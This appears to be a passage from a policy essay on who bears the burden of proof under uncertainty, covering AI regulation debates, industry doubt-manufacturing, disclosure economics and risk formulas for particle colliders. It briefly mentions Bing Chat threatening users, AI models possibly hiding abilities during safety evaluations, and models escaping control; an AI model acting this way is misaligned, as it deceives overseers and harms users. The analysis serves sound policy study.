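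In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This proof-of-harm rule sets a high bar, so developers would benefit greatly from uncertainty. If a model's risk might be 0.1 or 5 in 1,000 and nobody could tell which, the government would almost certainly lose. It might also lose if it proved a serious danger that was still a year away.

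The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Their criticism suggests that the main bill would let the government act on weaker evidence. If so, doubt about the risk would protect developers less. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence altogether. Under an unconditional ban, developers would have no reason to produce a better estimate of the risk, except to persuade Congress to repeal the ban.

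### Whether calls for evidence repeat the tobacco strategy

California's law followed a dispute over how much evidence lawmakers should wait for. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

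Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that such demands can repeat the strategy of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations that warn against acting on uncertain evidence, leave out the names, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren's letter, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990.

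The quotations' similar wording is a poor guide to motive, because people who honestly lack evidence ask for more research in much the same words as people who are hiding it. The tobacco companies' demands were dishonest because their own scientists had already found much of the evidence.

Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which is that if companies decide what outsiders can study, a government that waits for published evidence lets those companies influence when it acts. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from it.

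Published evidence also tends to leave out dangers that have not yet occurred. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the upper bound on the risk of disaster was still about one in eight per flight, even based on the fleet's record.

Casper and colleagues conclude from this that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they see it as a reason to pass *process* rules, which govern how developers work and can make them produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only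 one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published in 2024. Bommasani's group wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to each, a list of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to use in which circumstances. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. They also worry that others could use similar arguments to stall.

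They also found that five of the 17 had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. The article should have disclosed these ties to readers.

However, the omission shows only that the group had an interest in the outcome, which doesn't establish a strategy. No internal document suggests that the group doubted its argument or knew of a danger it wanted to hide. Bommasani and Percy Liang, one of the five, had helped produce an index that measures how little AI companies disclose, which the tobacco industry's allies would have been very unlikely to do. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions about people who call for evidence, and they thank Bommasani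 for discussing their paper with them.

Bommasani's later work comes closer to the position of Casper and colleagues, whether or not he meant it as a reply. Newsom asked for expert advice after his veto, and the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) states that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. It recommends policies that generate evidence, including independent evaluations, whistleblower protections and reporting of harmful incidents, all of which Casper and colleagues also list.

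The two groups still differ in emphasis on substantive limits, though neither proposes a bounding rule. Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence before governments impose costly limits, while Casper and colleagues stress the danger of waiting too long for that evidence.

### The evidence that businesses submit

If businesses ask for evidence-based regulation, one can check how much evidence they give regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues did this in November for 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information about AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

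In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that this pattern "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

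The figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Trade associations often speak for the same businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, so businesses may leave some of the formal argument to their associations. The business category also includes firms that do not develop AI, and the study did not check whether the firms that cited little were the ones demanding evidence. Citation counts also do not measure the quality of the sources.

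The study also found little sign of a pattern that other researchers had seen in comments on tobacco rules, where opponents relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest and on work without peer review. In the AI comments, businesses were no more likely than others to cite research that had not been peer reviewed, after adjustment for differences between organisations. Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures contradict this, since about 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

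### The charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger

In September 2026 critics accused AI companies of the opposite fault. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that days later the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development.

*'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a television interview in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of the world ending by 2030 irresponsible and put the chance at 0%. He accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns, which he saw as a matter for engineers. The warnings made no sense to him, so he reasoned that the people giving them must have ulterior motives, though he said he did not know what these were. He suspected that the companies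 were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He objected to their requests for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would take precedence over product liability.

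Others thought the warnings served to keep out competitors. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes their theory that frightened voters will demand regulation, and that the leading companies will shape it so that newcomers cannot afford to comply. The researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's resignation the start of a sophisticated public relations operation. He pointed out that some of the people who spread the news belonged to funding networks backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that this "psy op" had been in preparation for a long time.

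Critics also suggested a financial motive, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

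### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also points to people who gave up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and his refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

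Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he worried that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate. He was proposing something similar in 2026. Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be very foolish.

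The first argument shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but not that the fear is correct. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The second argument is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, because he could hardly have been protecting a company he founded seven or eight years later. A sincere person can still exaggerate when it is useful, or ask for rules that happen to suit his company.

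The evidence on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more mixed. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But Hong notes that Altman argued against regulation before he joined the calls for it. He may have changed his mind because the models became more dangerous or because the politics changed, and his public statements alone cannot show which.

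### Evidence of strategy

The critics have produced no internal document in which a company plans to exaggerate the danger. The funding links Thayer cites show that some of the people raising the alarm have shared interests, and Huang infers a hidden motive mainly because he doesn't believe the warnings himself. The warnings are also a strange way to attract investors, since they give the government a reason to delay the products those investors are paying for.

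Anthropic's draft bill is a better reason for suspicion. The company's leaders warn the public that the danger is serious and uncertain, but under the draft this uncertainty would not be enough to stop a model, so a restriction would need much stronger proof than a warning. The draft would also override some state laws, which gives some support to Huang's remark about relief from existing laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

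Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the high bar. It may have thought a stricter bill could not pass, or feared that a government would abuse a broader power. The draft also counts against the theory that the company is exaggerating danger to get its competitors banned. Anyone with that plan would want a rule under which doubt alone could stop a model, but the draft requires proof.

Huang also has an interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use and a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. His 0% is obviously false precision, since no evidence about a new technology could support an upper bound of exactly zero, although he was speaking loosely on television. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that only weeks earlier he had advised developers to pace themselves if they felt out of control.

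Huang's statements are compatible, although his standards appear to shift. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he also argued that "we have to shut the labs down" if the developers insist their products cannot be controlled. He seems to have believed throughout that companies should continue if they control their products and otherwise stop. As with Amodei, his opinion coincides with his company's interest, and nobody has shown that it is insincere.

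### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four non-profits took the companies' warnings literally and, on November 12, 2026, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves. The court has not yet ruled.

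The plaintiffs want the kind of halt a bounding rule would produce, but the law puts the burden of proof on them, so they rely on incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own admissions. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable". A chief executive's warning is useful to them because courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. The warning is weaker evidence of how large the risk is, since calling a catastrophe possible does not show that it is likely.

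Using warnings this way could teach companies to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues report that lawyers already commonly advise companies to be careful about what employees write down, because an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later persuade a jury against the company. The researchers cite a 1981 ruling against Ford as a precedent for companies losing cases over risks they had discussed internally. The lawsuit extends this penalty to public warnings, much as Anthropic's old policy had given the company a reason not to conclude that its own models were dangerous.

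The companies' leaders have kept giving warnings so far. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, less than three weeks after the lawsuit. But that is a short time to judge by, and the leaders have political reasons to keep giving general warnings.

The lawsuit is more likely to affect specific written statements, such as an estimate that a particular model has a 2% chance of escaping control. These would be more useful to a plaintiff than a speech about humanity's future, and companies could omit most of them without anyone noticing. California's ban on misleading statements discourages companies from replacing such an estimate with false reassurance, but it does not require them to publish a probability. Casper and colleagues would require companies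 to document risks and let courts compare their records with those of competitors, so that a company with unusually thin records would have to explain them.

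## Whether opponents and developers are equally able to exploit uncertainty

Critics accused environmental campaigners of exploiting doubt long before anyone accused AI companies of exaggerating danger. In April 2008 the journalist Daniel Engber published a three-part series in Slate called "The Paranoid Style in American Science". Its second part, "An Uncertain Truth", described how companies manufacture doubt, then said of their activist opponents, "Doubt is their product, too." If a company's publicists say there is no proof that beryllium causes cancer, Engber wrote, activists reply that there is no proof it doesn't. The Pump Handle (2008), a public health blog, quoted the passage at length and disputed it.

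Engber's examples included a consumer group's statement that "questions have been raised" about the sweetener aspartame, and another group's warning that scientists do not fully understand what irradiation does to food. Almost nobody could prove such statements false, and they take no effort to write. In the third part of his Slate series, he wrote that creationists "need only the shadow of a doubt", as do tobacco companies, drug makers and environmentalists.

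### The case that the two sides are alike

Engber's claim is most convincing under a bounding rule, where opponents win as long as one doubt survives.

Suppose the tolerance limit is 1 in 1,000 and an opponent spends an afternoon describing a new way for a product to fail. The developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, to show by testing alone that the risk is within the limit, and cannot sell the product in the meantime. The opponent can then describe another possible failure. Even if the developer has a 95% chance of answering each doubt to the regulator's satisfaction, the chance of answering all of 20 independent doubts is about 36%.

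Blocking a product can also do harm. Engber imagined a genetically engineered rice that could feed thousands or millions of people, but whose developer had to prove it harmless "beyond any possible doubt". Under that rule, a "whisper of uncertainty" would be enough to block it.

The Pump Handle replied that genuine uncertainty, which is common in early research, differs from the uncertainty that companies create by commissioning studies designed to exonerate a product. In some disputes, it added, everyone agrees on the facts, such as that pollen from GM crops will spread to other crops, but people disagree about whether the benefits are worth it. The blog conceded that David Michaels, whose book on corporate doubt had prompted Engber's article, himself objected to some campaigns, including those against food irradiation.

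The reply shows that campaigners' doubts can be genuine, but it compares honest campaigners with dishonest companies, when either side can have genuine doubts or exaggerate them. A different weakness in Engber's argument is that it depends on a rule so strict that even slight doubt is enough to justify prohibition.

Sachs rejects rules that halt any risky activity until someone proves it safe. His strong precautionary principle applies only when there is some credible evidence of a serious threat. The developer would then have to quantify the risk and give regulators the relevant data, such as accident probabilities and health studies.

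Sachs also answers the rice example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had called the strong principle "literally paralyzing", because inaction also carries risks and so the principle would forbid it too. Sachs replies that a law could let developers proceed if they prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. He adds that the United States already applies strong precaution in many licensing systems, including drug approval, without paralysis. This defends his own principle well, but it is less helpful to a strict bounding rule, which takes no account of benefits. He also leaves legislators to decide how serious a threat must be and how much evidence is enough, and both sides would fight over those terms.

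### Why companies prefer not to know

Sachs expects companies to do more research if they have to prove their case. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, explains why a proof-of-harm rule encourages them to do less. A safety study is expensive, and even a good result cannot prove a product safe, since it may show only that rats who ate the substance did not get cancer. A bad result usually does lasting damage, even when nobody is sure it applies to people. Customers seldom reward a company for safety research, but injured people can use it in court, so the company is often better off not doing the research.

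The gaps in the data fit this account. Wagner reports that in 1984 no toxicity tests existed for more than 38,000 substances in commercial use, about 80% of the total. In 1998 at least a third of the toxic chemicals produced in the largest volumes still fell short of minimal testing standards, according to the lowest of three estimates, which came from the chemical industry's trade association.

One of her cases concerns tampons and toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous bacterial illness. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons. A court found that, by the time of the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. When a government agency investigated, its second study identified the bacterium responsible in only three to four weeks.

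A lack of data can also hurt a company whose product is safe. Merrell Dow had done little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, before it began selling the drug. People who blamed Bendectin for birth defects benefited from the missing data and won some early cases, even though they had the burden of proof. Later research found that the drug caused such defects extremely rarely, if at all.

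A bounding rule removes much of a company's incentive to remain ignorant of its product's risks, because it cannot sell a product it has not tested. But good test results still cannot rule out every harm, and this now helps opponents, who can always name one that nobody has tested for. Some of these doubts will be right. Wagner cites a study which found that within 25 years, 20% of new drugs turned out to have serious or life-threatening side effects that were unknown or undisclosed when regulators approved them.

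### Data, money and the choice of tests

Developers keep some advantages even when they bear the burden of proof. They usually know the product best, pay for the studies and decide which tests to run. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, describes companies that commission a new study when the first does not give the result they want. Suppose a product is harmful and each study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If a company runs five studies, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss the harm, and the company can submit that one.

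Opponents may have little independent research to reply with. The leaded petrol industry had a near monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s, according to the European Environment Agency. The agency also reports that the EU spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, of which only about 3% went to studying possible hazards. A bounding rule would not change that balance unless governments also paid for more independent research.

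A party with more money can also submit more information to an agency. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, points out that American administrative law does nothing to control the flow of information into an agency, and unintentionally encourages participants to overwhelm the agency. An overwhelmed agency leaves a product on sale under a proof-of-harm rule but fails to approve it under a bounding rule, so a bounding rule gives a developer more reason to be brief and an opponent more reason to file hundreds of objections. Most campaign groups could not afford to file that many, as Nevada did over Yucca Mountain, but a state or a commercial rival could.

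### When silence counts as bad news

In economists' simplest model of when a party will reveal private evidence, the party can hide a study but cannot fake one. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) concluded that buyers will assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose five developers have each studied their own product, and the studies put the risks at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10,000. A regulator knows these five figures but not which developer has which. If everyone stays silent, the regulator assumes that each product has the average risk, 3. The developers with 1 and 2 can do better by publishing, so they do. The average of the remaining three is 4, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The average is then 4.5, so the developer with 4 also publishes. Only the developer with 5 is still silent, and the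 regulator can infer its figure by elimination.

Under a bounding rule, a developer that submits nothing fails, so the law in effect presumes that a silent developer has bad results. A proof-of-harm rule counts silence in the developer's favor, so the developer with the worst study has the most to gain by hiding it.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails if the regulator does not know whether a developer has a study at all. Suppose half of all developers have none, and that their products have an average risk of 3. If the developers whose studies found risks of 4 and 5 stay silent, the regulator cannot tell them apart from the developers without studies. The average risk among all the silent developers is about 3.4, so the products with risks of 4 and 5 look safer than they are. The developer with a risk of 3 still publishes, because its product is safer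 than that average.

A bounding rule solves this problem only in part. Developers can no longer use a lack of studies as an excuse, but the regulator may still not know how many studies a developer ran, and so may be unable to tell a developer that submitted only its best studies from one that ran no others.

Opponents can hide evidence even more easily than developers can. Nobody expects a campaign group to have tested a product, so nobody becomes suspicious when it reports no reassuring results. It can also share only the alarming ones among others' studies, as the propagandist did in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

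When disclosure is costly, opponents and developers may not publish what the other side leaves out. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that each party may then reveal less because it expects the other to reveal more, and that a decision-maker can end up worse off with an additional source of information.

### Stopping while ahead

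A developer can also exploit uncertainty without hiding results. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research, makes every result public, and wants approval whether the product is good or bad. Its main example is American drug approval, where since 1938 manufacturers have had to submit safety data before selling a drug. The applicant stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval, and gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify the cost.

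Suppose a product is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the regulator approves it if the probability of safety reaches 90%, and the applicant gives up if that probability falls to 10%. Half of all products are approved, and one in ten of those is unsafe. One in ten safe products never reaches the market.

If the regulator raises its standard to 99%, approval takes longer and costs more, so the applicant gives up sooner, say at 30%. Only one in 100 approved products is now unsafe, but about 43% of the safe products are abandoned. The 10% and 30% are invented, but Henry and Ottaviani prove that a higher standard makes the applicant give up earlier.

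Prohibiting products whose risk has not been bounded lets opponents stop a safe product without persuading anyone it is dangerous. Each further test they persuade the regulator to demand makes the applicant more likely to abandon the product. Developers will tend to submit evidence that barely meets the standard, so a narrow pass does not by itself suggest cheating.

Henry and Ottaviani find that strict standards can do more harm than good when research is expensive, partly because the two researchers count the applicant's profits as a benefit to society. When a catastrophe is possible, a wrong approval could do enough harm to justify losing many safe products. They also note that private results would not change the outcome if the applicant could verifiably disclose them and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. A regulator who cannot see how long it lasted faces Dye's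 problem again.

### How much doubt is worth paying for

In *Manufacturing Doubt*, Bramoullé and Orset (2015) calculate how much an industry will spend on reassuring reports if the government follows public opinion and the public mistakes these reports for independent science. In their model, as scientists become surer of harm, the industry first spends more and then suddenly stops.

In the worked example, the industry starts buying reports when scientists put the probability of harm at 30%, and then buys just enough to keep the public's estimate at 30%. Suppose each report halves the public's odds of harm. The industry needs one or two reports when scientists put the probability at 50%, four or five at 90%, and just over six at 97%. Above 97%, the reports cost more than they are worth to the industry, so it stops buying them and the public's estimate jumps to match the scientists'.

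The cigarette companies kept denying harm for decades after their own scientists had found the evidence overwhelming. The model leaves out lawsuits, which may explain part of the difference, since an admission would have helped the people suing the companies.

Similar arithmetic applies to an opponent who wants to make a product look dangerous, although Bramoullé and Orset do not model a bounding rule. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and each alarming report doubles the odds the regulator assigns to harm. If the accepted upper bound is 1 in 2,000, one or two reports will push it over the limit. If it is 1 in a million, the opponent needs about ten. Opponents are therefore most likely to succeed against products that would only just pass, including those whose developers stopped testing as soon as they could. A regulator who discounts partisan reports would be harder to sway in either direction.

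The two sides also differ in what they can spend. A cigarette company could fund its efforts to create doubt with revenue from the sales that doubt protected. A campaign group that stops a product may attract donations, but it doesn't earn the profits that the developer loses. Bramoullé and Orset expect that adding an environmental lobby to their model would make companies spend more on creating doubt, but perhaps give up earlier.

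### The cases compared

| Case | Who bore the burden | Who gained from doubt | Evidence of intent | Error that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Regulators | Cigarette companies | Strong: internal plans, and company scientists who contradicted public claims | Decades of avoidable harm |
| Climate | Regulators | Fossil fuel companies | Strong: campaign plans and Exxon's own forecasts | Probably slower action on emissions |
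| Worst-case analysis, 1978–86 | Federal agencies, which had to analyse the worst case | Opponents of projects | Weak against challengers; some uneven standards at agencies | Long delays, with unknown benefits to health |
| GM maize in the EU | Applicants | Opponents of GM crops | Selective presentation by Séralini's team; Monsanto files on its campaign against the study | Probably a false alarm over NK603; years of delay for other maize |
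| Reactor Safety Study | Nobody, since no licence depended on it | Critics of nuclear power | A misleading summary, but no sign of deceit in the calculations | Error ranges that were too narrow |
| Yucca Mountain | Department of Energy | Nevada | Nevada's open opposition; fabricated records within the project | No repository, mainly because of politics |
| Bank capital | Banks, whose models had to pass tests | Nobody; banks gained from low, confident estimates | Estimates that fell when banks needed capital; Senate findings on JPMorgan | Too little capital |
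| Anthropic's rule-out standard | Anthropic | Advocates of stricter safeguards | Karnofsky's account of pressure; uneven follow-up of survey answers | None established |

The companies' advantage in the first two cases came partly from the rule, but controlling the evidence also helped developers under stricter rules. Banks chose their own models, and Anthropic designed the survey that helped it rule out a dangerous capability. The opponents' advantage depended more on what decision-makers would accept. European governments could vote against a crop without giving a scientific reason, but Nevada had to support each objection with facts or expert opinion.

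The table shows more serious harm from doubt about danger than from doubt about safety. Bramoullé and Orset cite a similar finding by the European Environment Agency, which examined 88 claimed false alarms as part of a larger study and found that genuine false alarms were much rarer than warnings governments wrongly ignored. This is limited evidence about bounding rules, because most of the agency's cases arose where someone had to show harm first. The harm from a false alarm is also harder to see, since nobody can identify the people an abandoned product would have helped.

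### Why company files reveal more

The evidence of intent to exploit uncertainty is strongest against companies, but investigators have had far better access to their files. According to Nieman Reports, documents from lawsuits revealed industry's campaigns against public health science. People who believe a product injured them can sue its maker, and the court can order the maker to hand over internal papers. Someone who loses the benefit of a safe product because of a false alarm would rarely have grounds to sue the campaigners who raised it.

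The lack of an incriminating document is therefore weaker evidence of innocence for a campaign group than for a company. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a party did or did not plan to mislead people, and that any plan would leave a written record. If lawsuits would expose a company's record 60% of the time, finding nothing should reduce the suspicion from 50% to about 29%. If they would expose a campaign group's record only 5% of the time, finding nothing should reduce it only to about 49%. In either case, a lack of evidence is never a reason to become more suspicious.

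Campaigners may also have less to hide. Tobacco companies could deceive people about their own research because outsiders had not seen it. A campaign group seldom has private test results, so any evidence it exaggerates is usually published, and other people can check it.

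## Rules on which doubts and which estimates count

Investigators can seldom prove why a party raised a doubt or reported a low estimate. A regulator can avoid the question of motive by judging the doubt or estimate itself, under rules that apply to everyone. The rules have to work against both opponents who exaggerate uncertainty and developers who understate it.

### An entry test for doubts

A regulator could refuse to consider a doubt until the person raising it explains how the harm would happen, offers some evidence, and names a result that would resolve the doubt. The 1986 American wording on credible evidence and the European ruling against "mere conjecture" roughly cover the first two requirements. The third matters most under a bounding rule, because a doubt that no result could resolve might block an activity forever.

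Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010), applied a test of this kind to an extreme doubt. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to raise the energy of its Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre tunnel. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that would destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years. She wanted the German government to press CERN to run the collider at a lower energy until someone had disproved the danger empirically.

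The court started from something close to a bounding rule. It held that the state must act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and that science must practically exclude a disaster of apocalyptic scale. But however large the harm she feared, the woman first had to show that there was a danger. She could not do this by demanding that the government refute her, or by expressing a general distrust of physics. Some of her argument relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

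The court also refused to accept chains of events that nobody could check independently. It reasoned that people could otherwise stop any research project by devising warnings for that purpose.

An entry test would exclude the doubts that are easiest to raise, such as the statement that "questions have been raised" about aspartame. It would have admitted Séralini's rat study, because the study proposed a mechanism, offered some evidence and made a claim that a larger trial could check. It might have excluded the later, almost untestable suggestion that traces in ordinary feed had harmed the control rats too.

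A developer could exploit the test by withholding evidence that supports a doubt. Outsiders who suspect that an AI model hides its abilities during safety evaluations cannot produce much evidence without access to the model. Under a fair test, an objector would therefore need less evidence when the developer has refused to share the relevant data.

No entry test can admit a danger that nobody has imagined. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the American nuclear test Castle Bravo of March 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A general warning beforehand that the designers might have missed something would have been correct, but it would have failed the entry test.

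The German court accepted this drawback, holding that some uncertainty always remains beyond the limits of current knowledge and that all citizens must bear it. This is reasonable for most research, but a regulator may want to allow for unimagined dangers when the worst outcome is the death of everyone. Since nobody can describe such a danger, the allowance has to go into the risk estimate.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

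Ord and colleagues provide a formula for this allowance. They point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The first part is the reported risk times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

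Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The chance of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reported risk. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The correction matters mainly for very small estimates. If the report's risk estimate had been 10%, the same assumptions would barely have changed it. Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate, but an estimate close to zero can't fall much.

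To find a realistic flaw rate, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make serious mistakes. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

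### The formula and particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two colliders. The first was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Before it began operating, physicists considered whether it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis used the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. If those collisions produced dangerous strange matter, it would end up in stars and make them explode more often than they do. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

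This argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The second part of the formula would then exceed the reported risk unless the risk given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The safety case had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the 1999 figure. Correcting a flaw in a safety argument will often leave its conclusion standing, as it did here.

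For the Large Hadron Collider, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments, each of which is needed only if the one before it fails:

- Several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
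- If they were stable and had no charge, they would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this design because independent arguments are unlikely to fail together, but they still wanted more work before the collider started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the second part of the formula must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a flaw rate of only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had argued for a figure that low, but CERN still went ahead with the collider.

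Extremely small estimates add little, whatever their basis. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake is so much larger that a figure of 10⁻²⁰ would have given the same total risk.

### Who chooses the flaw rate

An opponent can abuse the formula without finding a mistake in the argument. For the report that puts the risk at one in a billion, the opponent could assert that one such argument in ten is flawed, and that the risk is 10% if this one is. The total risk would then be 1 in 100, ten thousand times higher than with the earlier figures. A developer could assert a flaw rate of one in a million instead, lowering the total to about two in a billion. The developer could also present several arguments as independent when they share an assumption, as Anthropic's four reasons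 for ruling out severe misalignment may do.

A regulator could prevent much of this by setting the flaw rate itself, based on an audit of how often comparable safety reports have contained serious mistakes. The risk given a flaw is harder to set. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it is for colliders, so a regulator would have to apply one conventional figure to everyone. If both numbers were 1 in 1,000, no single argument could support a risk estimate below one in a million. A developer seeking credit for a lower risk would need a second, independent argument.

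This would make the strictest limits very hard to meet. Under Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year, a developer with a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000 even if its main argument is wrong.

Critics worried that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. The formula therefore needs a rule limiting it to activities with a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe.

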